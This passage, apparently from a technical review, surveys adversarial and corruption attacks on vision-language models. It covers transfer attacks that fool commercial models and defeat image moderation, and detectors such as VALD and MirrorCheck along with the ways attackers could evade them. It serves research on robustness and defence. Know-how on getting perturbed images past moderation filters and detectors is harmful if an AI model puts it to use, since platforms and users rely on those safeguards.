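| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

The worst result, Gemma 3's loss of 32.1 points under the "upsample" distortion, is also the hardest to interpret. Saxena and colleagues describe the distortion only as enlargement by interpolation, up to six times. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, and Gemma 3 resizes its input to 896 × 896 pixels anyway, so it should have received almost the same image as without the distortion. The code may also have cropped the enlarged picture, in which case most of the scene was missing and no model could have answered properly. Until someone checks this, it would be rash to conclude that enlarging an image lowers scores by 30 points, especially since Schild and de Melo saw several models improve slightly at 1.5 times the original size.

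Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Some of these losses aren't mistakes by the model. Mirroring swaps left and right, and inversion turns red into cyan, so the original answer to a question about position or colour may be wrong for the altered picture. The upside-down result is more useful in practice, because a lost orientation tag can also turn a picture upside down.

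Within a single distortion, damage mostly grows with visible severity. At the mildest strength, 304 of the 378 model-distortion pairs lost a point or less. At the strongest, only 94 did, and 38 lost more than ten points. The average rank correlation between strength and loss was 0.71, where 1 would mean that every step up did more damage. In 30.2 percent of cases, however, a stronger version did less damage than a weaker one. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since the count includes differences of a single question.

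When comparing different types of distortion, how bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much a model's score will fall. JPEG compression at quality 20 leaves obvious blocks, yet it lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than a point. The mildest glass blur, which scatters neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average. Saxena and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that distortions of this kind disturb the contents of the encoder's patches, while changes in brightness or compression leave the layout of each patch intact.

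Glass blur also did less damage at higher settings. Only the strength of the blurring increases from one level to the next, and a stronger blur may smooth over the scattered pixels, so the "low" setting might not be the least damaging.

Model families differ in how robust they are to the same corruption. Under the strongest shot noise, the accuracy of Gemma 3 and the InternVL models fell by more than 12 points, while that of the Qwen and Molmo models fell by between 5 and 6. Larger models were not always more robust. The Qwen models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters both lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8 percent of settings. Someone who expects grainy night-time photographs should test the exact model they plan to use.

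Models can answer many MMBench questions from a blurry picture. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for questions whose answers are more sensitive to image quality. They kept 849 of 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing tests, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers as the picture got worse. This selection increased the share of maps, charts and web pages and reduced the share of simple scenes. The resulting test, BENCH-C, applies 19 corruptions at five strengths.

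The 13 open models lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points of accuracy when the pictures were corrupted. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most, although it was the most accurate model on both the clean pictures (66.7 percent) and the corrupted ones (55.2 percent). OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in a smaller test with 100 of the questions, so the problem isn't confined to open models.

The net loss in accuracy understates how often corruption changes answers. For every thousand pairs of clean and corrupted pictures, about 120 answers went from right to wrong and 48 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 72 answers although 168 had switched. Corruption overturned 23 percent of the answers that had been right. The corrections are not reassuring, because a model that can no longer make out the picture will sometimes pick the right option by chance. Sui and colleagues also read them as a sign of instability,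 since stronger corruption helped some wrong answers while doing more damage to the right ones. Blur did the most harm to answers that had been right.

These rates overestimate what we would see in ordinary use, because Sui and colleagues chose the questions for their sensitivity. The rates are a better guide than MMBench for a system that reads medicine labels or charts, where the answer depends on a few small marks. Neither test combines several corruptions in one picture, as happens when someone takes a photograph in poor light and forwards it through a messaging app.

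### What a transfer attack does

An adversarial perturbation can lower accuracy far more than random noise that changes a picture by a similar amount. In VLM-RobustBench, the middle strength of Gaussian noise changes each channel value by about 12 levels on average. It isn't among the five worst distortions of that strength for any of the nine models, so it can't have lowered any model's accuracy by more than 7.3 points. The adversarial perturbations in the September 2026 tests changed each value by about 9 levels on average and lowered accuracy on questions about pictures by more than 40 points. The models and questions were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the gap is wide, and it fits a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that, for images of handwritten digits, the direction of a change mattered far more than its size.

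A transfer attack pushes the encoder's output towards its output for another picture, called the target, whereas noise pushes it in no particular direction. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of an ostrich until the surrogate encoders represent it much like a photograph of people riding an elephant, expecting a commercial model's encoder to do the same.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, found some support for that expectation. They compared how two CLIP encoders and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5, represent the same 1,000 captioned photographs, and the representations were partly similar. In their ostrich example, all 19 models whose replies they print described people on an elephant. They picked that example to illustrate the attack, though, so the success rates over many images are better evidence.

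### O-Attack's results

Nie and colleagues tested their method, O-Attack, on 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They altered these towards 1,000 target photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They didn't query the commercial models while preparing the images. For comparison, they ran six earlier attacks on the same task. All the figures come from their own tests.

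| Model | M-Attack | Best of six earlier attacks | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 76.2% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
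| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 47.2% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 65.5% (M-Attack-V2) | 77.1% |

The paper shortens "Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite" to "Gemini 3.1", which could make readers think it tested Google's largest model. It lists the Grok model as 4.3 in the main results but as 4.1 Fast in the list of model identifiers. At least four of the ten "commercial" models also have openly available weights, although the attack did not use those weights. Nie and colleagues warn against applying a result for one model version to others in the same family.

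On 14 other models, the average success rate was 81.7 percent. LLaVA-1.6 was the easiest to fool, at 95.5 percent, possibly because its predecessor is built on a CLIP encoder, the same kind that O-Attack uses as a surrogate. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite was the hardest, at 49.2 percent, and none of the earlier attacks had exceeded 23.4 percent on it. The paper doesn't explain why it is more resistant.

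Preparing one image took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. An operator watching for long series of suspicious queries would see nothing until the finished image arrived.

#### What counts as a success

To score an attack, Nie and colleagues had the target model describe both the altered picture and the genuine target picture. Another language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were in meaning, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. They instructed this judge to ignore small differences in detail and to reserve scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details.

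A success therefore means that the model reported roughly the subject the attacker intended. Traces of the original image often remained in the answers. When the attack altered a photograph of a motorboat to make models report a field of sheep, most reported sheep inside a truck or trailer, and some still mentioned the Yamaha logo on the boat. Success rates fell as Nie and colleagues raised the threshold, and for many models they approached zero at the strictest settings.

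The tests show that an attacker can replace the general content of a photograph, but not that an attacker can change a single exact detail, such as the dose on a medicine label from one tablet to four, while leaving the rest of the model's reading intact. That would be a different and possibly harder task.

The criterion can also make an attack look less harmful than it is. If the model describes something other than the ostrich or the elephant, the attack counts as a failure even though the answer is wrong. In another printed example, the target was a marina, and Gemma 3 described a busy street with buses and Chinese signs. The attacker did not get the intended answer, but the description would still mislead a user who needed to know what the original photograph showed.

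#### Smaller budgets

Nie and colleagues repeated the test at lower budgets on the first six models in the table above. The average for these six at 16/255 is higher than the average for all ten because three of the four models left out were among the more resistant.

| Budget | Average change per channel value (O-Attack) | M-Attack | Best earlier attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 5.7 levels | 12.2% | 34.3% | 47.7% |
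| 12/255 | 7.8 levels | 29.7% | 60.2% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 9.4 levels | 39.7% | 69.7% | 81.4% |

The attack kept more than half of its success rate when its budget was halved. At 8/255, O-Attack still fooled Qwen 3.5 in 59 percent of cases, but Kimi K2.5 in only 25 percent. The rates for individual models at the two lower budgets are all whole-number percentages, which suggests samples of about 100 images. Small differences between models at those budgets may therefore be due to chance, but the overall trend is too steep for chance to explain.

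### Questions and content moderation

An altered image might mislead a model less when the model answers a specific question about the original picture than when it describes the image freely. Nie and colleagues tested this with 300 source images and 300 target images from VQA v2.0, a collection of photographs paired with questions about details such as colour or number. They asked the six models questions about the original photographs. Average accuracy fell from 60.7 percent on clean images to 16.1 percent on altered ones, with partial credit for answers that only some human annotators gave. Counting only exact matches, it fell from 50.3 to 12.1 percent.

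The attack greatly reduced the accuracy of all six models. Qwen 3.5 fell from 78.8 percent on clean images to 20.5 percent on altered ones, and GPT-5.4 fell from 69.6 to 21.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy after the attack, 7.4 percent, but it had scored only 45.2 percent on clean images. A model can score low on short-answer questions because of how it words its answers as much as because it misreads the image, so each model's drop is more informative than its final score. The same altered image also caused errors on different questions, so an attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

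For content moderation, the attacker's task is easier still, because a person who wants to post a forbidden picture can have the model describe any harmless scene. Nie and colleagues asked two models whether each image from UnsafeBench, a test set for image safety classifiers, contained a named type of unsafe content: illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content.

| Model | Unsafe images detected, unaltered | Unsafe images detected after O-Attack |
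|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

At these rates, a platform that relied on GPT-5.5 alone would miss 237 of 1,000 unsafe images without an attack and 909 with one. The models also explained their verdicts by describing violent pictures as harmless scenes, such as a decorated kitchen or people walking near a wall, so asking a model to justify its decision would not have exposed the mistake.

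The test used general-purpose models as moderators, so the results don't show how much would get past a large platform, which may combine several specialised classifiers with user reports and human reviewers. Nie and colleagues give no sample size alongside these figures, but with drops of more than 60 points, even a small sample would leave little doubt that the attack works on these two models.

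None of these tests included a defence against the attacker, such as purification, an encoder trained to resist perturbations, or a check that an adaptive attack would have to get past.

### New models and new attacks

The title of the 2025 paper on M-Attack, one of the six earlier attacks, claims an "Over 90% success rate" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Nie and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 29.1 percent of cases. The lower rate could mean that OpenAI's models had become much harder to fool within about a year.

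Some of the difference may come from the two papers using different thresholds or images. The thresholds may differ because Nie and colleagues credit the 0.5 cut-off to two papers other than M-Attack's. Still, M-Attack did no better than 52.2 percent on any of the ten commercial models, so newer models probably did become harder to fool with this attack.

O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 77.2 percent of the time, 48 points more often than M-Attack did in the new test. Both attacks were run on the same version of the model with the same perturbation budget, three surrogate encoders and judge, and they differed only in how they computed the perturbation. GPT-5.4 therefore already had the weakness when it resisted seven in ten M-Attack images, but M-Attack couldn't exploit it.

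The result can depend almost entirely on the choice of attack. Two of the six earlier attacks had average success rates of only 2.1 and 0.6 percent on the ten models, so an operator who tested with either one would have judged all ten models safe. A low success rate is good evidence of safety only against the attack tested, and testing with an older attack will tend to make a newer model look safer than it is. A high rate is more conclusive because it proves that at least one attack works.

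The evidence that these models are vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that O-Attack outperforms other attacks. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than competing ones, although Nie and colleagues did run the competing attacks using their original implementations. Even if O-Attack's advantage turned out to be smaller, the results for M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, two rival attacks from early 2026, would still show that several methods can fool most of these models more than half the time.

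### Whether more reasoning helps

In early 2025 OpenAI reported that letting its o1-preview and o1-mini models reason for longer made many attacks less likely to succeed, with some exceptions. This suggested an easy defence, since the user or operator can often set the amount of reasoning. But O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64 percent with no reasoning and 70 percent with high reasoning effort, and the average similarity to the target rose from 0.601 to 0.649. Nie and colleagues tried five levels of effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and saw no consistent fall in the success rate on either.

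The two findings overlap only in part, because OpenAI's tests dealt mainly with attacks in text. When a text contains a malicious instruction, the model still has the user's real request and its own rules. With more time, it can compare the instruction with both and detect that it doesn't belong. A perturbed image gives the model much less to compare, because further reasoning starts from the same altered visual tokens. Longer reasoning could even make the answer worse if it leads the model to settle on one consistent scene where a quick answer would have mixed two. This might have raised the similarity scores, but the test can't confirm it.

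The rise from 64 to 70 percent is also weak evidence that reasoning does harm. Nie and colleagues don't state the sample size for it. The whole-number rates in their budget test suggest that test used 100 images. If this one did too, the difference is six images and could easily be chance. The finding that reasoning brought no clear improvement is more dependable.

Saxena and colleagues tested how image corruption affects Qwen3-VL-8B when it answers directly, when it is asked to think step by step, and in a separately trained "Thinking" version. On MMBench, the average loss from corruption was about 2.5 points for direct answers, 3.2 points with the step-by-step request and 3.0 points for the Thinking version. On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking version lost 3.8 points, compared with roughly half a point for direct answers. The largest loss in any single setting on MMMU-Pro was 23.1 points for the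 Thinking version and 9.0 for direct answers.

Even after its average loss from altered pictures, the Thinking version scored about 46 percent on MMMU-Pro, down from 50.0 percent on clean pictures but well above the direct version's 35.2 percent on clean pictures. It may have lost more than the direct version because it could solve more of the problems that become unsolvable when a diagram is unreadable. Operators have good reason to turn reasoning up for difficult questions about images, but shouldn't count on it to make up for a bad picture.

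### What people can see

Nie and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, but they support this with measurements of pixel changes and a few sample pictures, and report no test with human viewers. O-Attack changes pixels by 9.4 levels on average, which is less than MPCAttack (10.6) and M-Attack-V2 (10.0) but more than M-Attack (8.7). Such averages are also a poor measure of visibility, because the eye is much more sensitive to some patterns than to others.

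If every channel of a mid-grey patch rises by 16 levels, from 120 to 136, a standard screen gives off about 31 percent more light there. White that drops by the same amount, from 255 to 239, loses about 14 percent. Anyone could see either difference between two plain patches side by side. People miss a perturbation of this size in a photograph because it varies from place to place and blends in with the texture.

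In one respect, O-Attack may be easier to spot than one would expect from its numbers. When Nie and colleagues amplified its perturbations, they found cleaner outlines of the target scene than in earlier attacks, whose perturbations looked more like irregular noise. Faint outlines across a clear sky might be noticeable. Some models may also have picked up visible traces. In the sheep example, two of the 19 models called the picture surreal and edited or digitally manipulated, and in the marina example Seed 2.0 Lite described a "distorted, glitched image". But most replies contained no such warning, and a model's remark is poor evidence of what a person would notice.

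An experiment could fairly easily settle whether people notice the alterations. People would look at altered and untouched photographs one at a time, at normal size and without the original for comparison, and say which seemed wrong. The results would probably depend on the picture and on how closely the person had reason to look. A moderator who spends two seconds on each thumbnail will miss things that a claims assessor would find in a full-size photograph of a dented car.

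An attacker can also make the changes harder to notice by reducing the perturbation budget. At 8/255, O-Attack still succeeded nearly half the time on average. When software passes images straight to a model, as when a shopping agent processes product photos overnight, nobody is looking at them.

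## Detecting altered images

A detector marks an image as clean or suspicious. It seldom has a trusted original for comparison, so it looks for side effects of the alteration. For instance, a model's description of an altered image may change after slight blurring, or a second model may describe it differently. Published detectors catch most images made by the attacks their designers tried. They do much worse when the attacker knows how the detector works, and most would mark a misrendered image as clean.

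### How many alarms are right

The detection rate is the share of altered images that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. To work out how likely a flagged image is to be altered, an operator needs both rates and also needs to know how common altered images are.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, of which 1 in 1,000 is adversarial, and its detector catches 95 percent of these with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The detector flags 95 of the 100 adversarial images, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 1.9 percent. The same detector looks very different when attacks are more common:

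| Share of images that are adversarial | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as in the first row, but few services receive anything like that mix. If 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.1 percent for half of the alarms to be right. Showing that a detector meets this rate takes thousands of clean images, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent could still produce no false alarms in a test of 1,000.

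### Comparing slightly changed copies

An attacker's optimiser fits a perturbation to exact pixel values, so blurring or compressing the image often weakens the perturbation's effect. An ordinary photograph of a dog still looks like a dog after the same changes. Software can therefore test for alteration by making slightly changed copies of an image and checking whether the model's output stays the same.

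*Feature Squeezing* (2017) applied this idea to image classifiers. One "squeezer" reduces the number of colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. Another smooths the picture, which removes large changes to a few. The detector compares the classifier's scores for the original and the squeezed copy, and flags the image if they differ by more than a threshold. The method reached 99.74 percent accuracy against two early attacks on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that accuracy against the stronger Carlini/Wagner attacks was 98.80 percent on handwritten digits and 87.50 percent on small colour photographs.

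The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) shows that an attacker can evade it by searching for a perturbation that produces the same wrong answer with and without squeezing. The original method also works poorly on vision-language models. When Fares, Ziu and colleagues adapted it to compare captions, its accuracy was between 51 and 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

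*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) develops the idea into a system for vision-language models that runs its computationally intensive steps only on suspicious images. The system makes ten changed copies of the image, using large crops, random masking of pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The vision encoder computes an embedding, a vector that summarises the content, for the original and each copy. If the copies' embeddings are, on average, similar enough to the original's, the image passes and the model answers as usual. The operator sets the threshold so that 95 percent of clean images pass, which requires no examples of attacks.

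If the image fails, the model describes the original and the ten copies separately. Software scores how similar each description is to all the others and raises an alarm if any two descriptions have sets of scores that differ too much. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, then combines the eleven descriptions into one without looking at the image. It keeps what most of them mention and drops what only one or two do. In one example, the model described the attacked original as a coconut beauty product but most of the copies as a snow-covered bench, and the combined description also described the bench.

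Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on 1,000 photographs with three small open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and a version of Qwen3-VL. Depending on the model and the attack, it detected 91.2 to 99.9 percent of the attacked images, and it wrongly flagged 4 to 7 percent of the clean ones. Most of the attacked images it missed were failed attacks that had barely changed the caption. Processing an image took 1.8 seconds with no defence, 1.9 seconds if the image passed the first check, and 22.9 seconds if it went through every stage.

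In a more realistic mix, with 95 percent of images clean, only about 57 percent of VALD's alarms were correct. At its rates for LLaVA, about 2.4 percent would be correct if 1 image in 1,000 were an attack. A false alarm does little harm here, because the user still gets an answer about 20 seconds later. Combining the descriptions didn't make captions of clean photographs worse. But the same step would be risky for the medicine label, because it could drop a dose that the model read in only one or two copies.

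The threshold needs adjusting for each kind of image. When Kadvil and colleagues used the same threshold on a second photo collection, false alarms increased, and invoices or screenshots would probably differ more from the original photos than that collection did. The first stage also needs the encoder's output, which providers of closed models generally don't expose. Their customers could still compare the written descriptions, which takes eleven requests per image.

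VALD's results show how an attacker could defeat it. M-Attack, one of the three attacks tested, includes random crops in its optimisation. When Kadvil and colleagues used crops as the only transformation, captions of M-Attack's images scored 0.359 for similarity to human captions, against 0.360 with no defence. Blur alone raised the score to 0.707. An attacker who also optimised against blur, compression and masking might make all four transformations useless, but none of the attacks tested was designed to defeat VALD.

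Some perturbed images are stable even without such precautions. A detector that treats stability as a sign of a clean image would let these through. Fu and Zhang describe a defence called TTC that deals with such "falsely stable" adversarial images. Ordinary errors can also repeat across copies. In a noisy picture of two motorcycles, the model reported three in most of the copies, and the combined description repeated the mistake.

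### Redrawing the picture from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024, revised May 2026) checks whether an image matches the model's description of it. The model describes the image, and an image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes a new picture from the description. One or more separate encoders then compute embeddings of both pictures, and the detector raises an alarm if their similarity falls below a threshold. For example, if an attack has made the model describe an ostrich as people on an elephant, the generator draws people on an elephant, and the two embeddings should be far apart.

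The generated picture never matches the original exactly, so clean and attacked images differ only in how similar the two pictures are. For BLIP-2, a captioning model from 2023, one encoder gave an average similarity of 0.71 for clean photographs and 0.44 for attacked ones, but some clean photographs scored as low as 0.15. Combining five encoders detected 78 to 91 percent of attacked images across four captioning and question-answering models, but also flagged about 9 to 22 percent of clean ones. If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images would actually be adversarial.

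These rates may even be a little optimistic. Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated clean from attacked images, but an operator has no images from future attackers to tune a threshold on. They also tested a version of the detector that picks its generator and encoders at random and slightly perturbs the encoders. In the comparison with other detectors, its scores mostly match the best of 15 settings for each model and attack.

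Even so, MirrorCheck didn't win every comparison. On MiniGPT-4, the randomised version was right 67 percent of the time, while JailGuard, which compares the model's answers to changed copies of the input, was right 85 percent. JailGuard also did better on OpenFlamingo, by 87 to 81 percent, and the two tied on LLaVA. In these tests the models answered questions instead of writing captions. A short answer such as "two" gives an image generator very little to draw, which may explain part of the difference. An operator could avoid this by asking for a full description alongside the answer.

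The comparison encoder has to be one that the perturbation doesn't fool. Fares and colleagues report a case where it evidently did. ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP, scored attacked images as more similar to their generated pictures (0.81) than clean images were to theirs (0.75), so the detector flagged 37 percent of the attacked images and 64 percent of the clean ones. We would expect this if the attack had targeted that encoder, because an attacked image and its generated picture would then have nearly the same embedding. Averaging over several encoders helped, but transfer attacks are also computed on several encoders at once.

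The check takes about 15 seconds per image, with 5 for the generator and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues say that cutting the generator from 50 steps to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds. That is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, since fewer generator steps wouldn't shorten the 10-second comparison.

### Disagreement with a second model

A detector can compare one model's reading of an image with another's, rather than redrawing the image, and flag the image if the two disagree. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* with Multi-Shield, which pairs an ordinary image classifier with CLIP.

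The classifier picks a label, for example "dog". CLIP then compares the picture with a short text for each possible label, such as "Picture of a dog" or "Picture of a parrot". The rejection score is

rejection score = highest similarity to any label's text − similarity to the text for the classifier's label.

If CLIP gives 0.28 for the parrot and 0.21 for the dog (invented figures), the score is the difference, 0.07, and Multi-Shield withholds its answer. When both models predict the same label, the score is zero and Multi-Shield returns the answer.

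Attacks at 8/255 left a standard classifier with no correct answers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Villani and colleagues added CLIP and withheld the answer when the two models disagreed. The system then gave a wrong answer on only 8.2 percent of attacked images and withheld its answer on nearly all the others. It also rejected some clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, about 1.8 percent of all images on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the published results imply 7.7 percent, although the text gives about 6. These percentages don't include answers withheld on images that the classifier gets wrong, so the total number of withheld answers is higher.

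An attacker who knew about CLIP and optimised against both models together reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images without a wrong answer from 91.8 to 20.4 percent. In the first test, the attacker had optimised against the classifier alone, so CLIP provided an independent check. CLIP would be a poor check against the transfer attacks of 2026, which are often computed on CLIP encoders.

A vision-language model writes free text, so there is no fixed list of labels to compare. A simple substitute is to use CLIP to score how well the model's answer fits the picture. When Fares and colleagues tried this, accuracy was only 51 to 62 percent. Flagging images on which five vision-language models gave different answers did slightly better, at 57 to 70 percent. Different models often describe the same clean photograph in different words, which causes false alarms, and a strong transfer attack can make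 them give the same wrong description. In the ostrich example of Nie and colleagues, all 19 models described people on an elephant, so a vote among them would not have flagged the image.

Multi-Shield is better suited to narrow tasks with meaningful labels, such as sorting product photos into categories. Villani and colleagues warn that it may not work with labels like "Class 1", because CLIP matches images to text and such labels don't describe what the images show.

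### Signals inside the model

The model's internal computations may also show traces of an attack. A language model computes attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. *PIP* (2024) reports that when the model gets a question unrelated to the picture, such as "Is there a clock?", these weights follow a regular pattern on clean images, which attacked images disturb. The method runs the model once more with the unrelated question, and a simple classifier labels the resulting pattern clean or adversarial.

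PIP detected more than 98 percent of attacked images, and more than 90 percent of the images it flagged had been attacked. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test images were attacked. If half were, PIP could have flagged as many as 11 percent of the clean images. At that rate, in a service where 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images might be actual attacks.

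The method is attractive because it needs only one extra question, whereas VALD needs ten extra descriptions for a suspicious image. However, only someone who runs the model can use the method, because commercial services don't normally return attention weights. The classifier also has to learn what attention patterns look like under attack, and an attacker with the model's weights could try to change the answer while keeping the pattern normal.

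### Misrendered images

Kadvil, Fares, Villani and their colleagues tested their detectors only on adversarial images, so how the detectors would handle misrendered ones can only be inferred. That depends largely on where the detector gets its pixels.

If the medicine label reaches the model sideways, every cropped, blurred or compressed copy is sideways too, so the encoder gives them similar embeddings and the image passes VALD's first check. The same happens when software drops a transparency layer and reveals a hidden picture, because the hidden picture is an ordinary image that survives all of these changes. A misrendered image can be stable under every transformation a detector applies, and may even be more stable than a clean image that is grainy or full of fine detail.

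MirrorCheck has the same weakness if it compares the generated picture with the pixels the model received. In the chart example, a person sees a rising share price, but the model receives the falling one underneath. The model describes a falling line, the generator draws one, and the two pictures match. If the comparison encoder instead receives the original file, correctly flattened by separate software, it gets the rising line, and the mismatch might show. This would work more reliably when the model describes a motorway as a nuclear explosion, because CLIP-style encoders are better at recognising subjects than at judging the slope of a line.

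Multi-Shield could detect a rotated photograph by chance if rotation impairs one of its two models more than the other, but this wouldn't help with a hidden picture that both models recognise. An unusual orientation might also disturb attention patterns, but PIP's classifier was trained to separate clean from adversarial images, not to flag a clear picture of the wrong thing.

Comparing the pixels directly is a better way to detect misrendering. A second program can process the original file independently, applying the orientation tag, colour profile and transparency. Software can then compare the result with the pixels that went to the model. The comparison needs a threshold because JPEG decoders differ slightly, but even a crude one would catch a rotated picture or a missing layer, since these change whole regions. This check needs no neural network and takes a fraction of a second. It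 would miss an error that both programs make, which could happen if they use the same library, for example.

### File hashes and provenance records

A file hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file. If someone changes even one pixel value, the hash almost certainly changes. A hospital that records the hash of each X-ray when the scanner saves it can later confirm that the file is unchanged. This check detects an adversarial perturbation added after that point, however small or cleverly chosen.

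A signed provenance record describes where an image file came from. It typically names the camera or program that made the image, lists later edits, and includes a hash of the content, all covered by a digital signature. Anyone with the signer's public key can check whether the record or the image has changed since the record was signed. The industry standard C2PA defines a widely used format for these records.

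A matching hash and a valid signature don't show that the model received the right picture. Both checks still pass when a program ignores the orientation tag on a photo of a medicine label and gives the model the label sideways, or when an image loses its transparency layer, or its small print in resizing. These changes happen after the check, to a copy of the pixels in memory. A file that contained a hidden picture when someone signed it will also pass, since its bytes haven't changed.

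A valid signature doesn't prove that an image's content is true. A seller can sign a perturbed product photo with their own valid key, and a camera will sign a photograph of a screen that shows a forged invoice. A missing record or a changed hash is weak evidence of tampering, because messaging apps often strip metadata and recompress pictures, which removes the record and changes the hash of a genuine photograph.

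An operator can check the rendering by hashing the final pixels instead of the file. The operator first runs a set of test images through the preprocessing routine, inspects the results by eye and records the hash of each pixel grid. After every software update, the operator runs the same images again. If a hash differs, the update has changed the rendering, and the operator can investigate whether the change matters. PNG test images work best because every correct decoder should produce the same pixel values from them.

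### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

The gap in difficulty between detecting an adversarial image and reading it correctly is smaller than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag the image as altered. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that withstands every perturbation up to a budget ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2.

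A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust for a given clean image if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered version within the budget, either rejects it or still gives the right label. If a detector is robust at 16/255 for a photograph of a parrot, it can be used to build a new classifier for versions of the photograph that an attacker has changed by up to 8/255. The classifier first runs the detector on the altered photograph and uses the label if the detector gives one. Otherwise, it searches all images within 8/255 of the altered photograph for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives it.

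The search always succeeds, because the clean photograph is within 8/255 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image first, that image is also within 8/255 of the altered photograph, so it is within 16/255 of the clean one. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be "parrot". A similar argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

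This classifier would have to search all the images within 8/255 of a photograph. Their number is astronomically large, and no known method can search them all reliably, so nobody could run the classifier in practice. Critics can fairly object that a classifier nobody can run proves little. Tramèr replies that the evidence suggests robust classifiers are held back by a shortage of training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. He concedes that nobody knows for certain whether extra computation could make classifiers more robust.

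The theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr looked at 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One was reported to have 75 percent accuracy under attack, while the best known classifier managed 30 percent at half the perturbation size. Another was reported to withstand changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Such claims arose mainly because most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attacks that took the detector into account. Detectors with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit the theorem closely. One had a guaranteed accuracy of 37 percent at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 39 percent for the best guaranteed classifier at 4/255.

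The same check works on Multi-Shield. With the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it failed on 7.3 percent of clean images and gave wrong answers on 8.2 percent of attacked ones. Even if these errors never overlapped, it would be robust on 84.5 percent of images at 8/255. That would imply a classifier with 84.5 percent accuracy at 4/255, while Tramèr put the best in 2021 at about 79 percent. Multi-Shield also uses two models that were not trained to resist attacks. These were reasons to suspect that a better attack would lower the figure, and the informed attacker did lower it.

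The theorem covers only detectors that withstand every perturbation within the budget, so it doesn't rule out one that catches the attacks people actually use. Many attackers will download a published method and never learn which detector they face. The proof also relies on distances that add up, which excludes patches, where the attacker covers one area of the picture with an arbitrary pattern. It assumes a fixed set of labels, and extending it to free-form answers would require a definition of when two answers count as the same. Rotation and other rendering faults move an image much further than any perturbation budget, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't cover checks that use information from outside the image, such as a hash of the original or a second photograph.

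### Using an alarm

If the service in the earlier example rejected every flagged image, it would turn away 4,995 legitimate images to stop 95 attacks. It makes more sense to give each flagged image a second check. Only 5,090 of the 100,000 images need one, so the second check can be slower and more expensive than the first.

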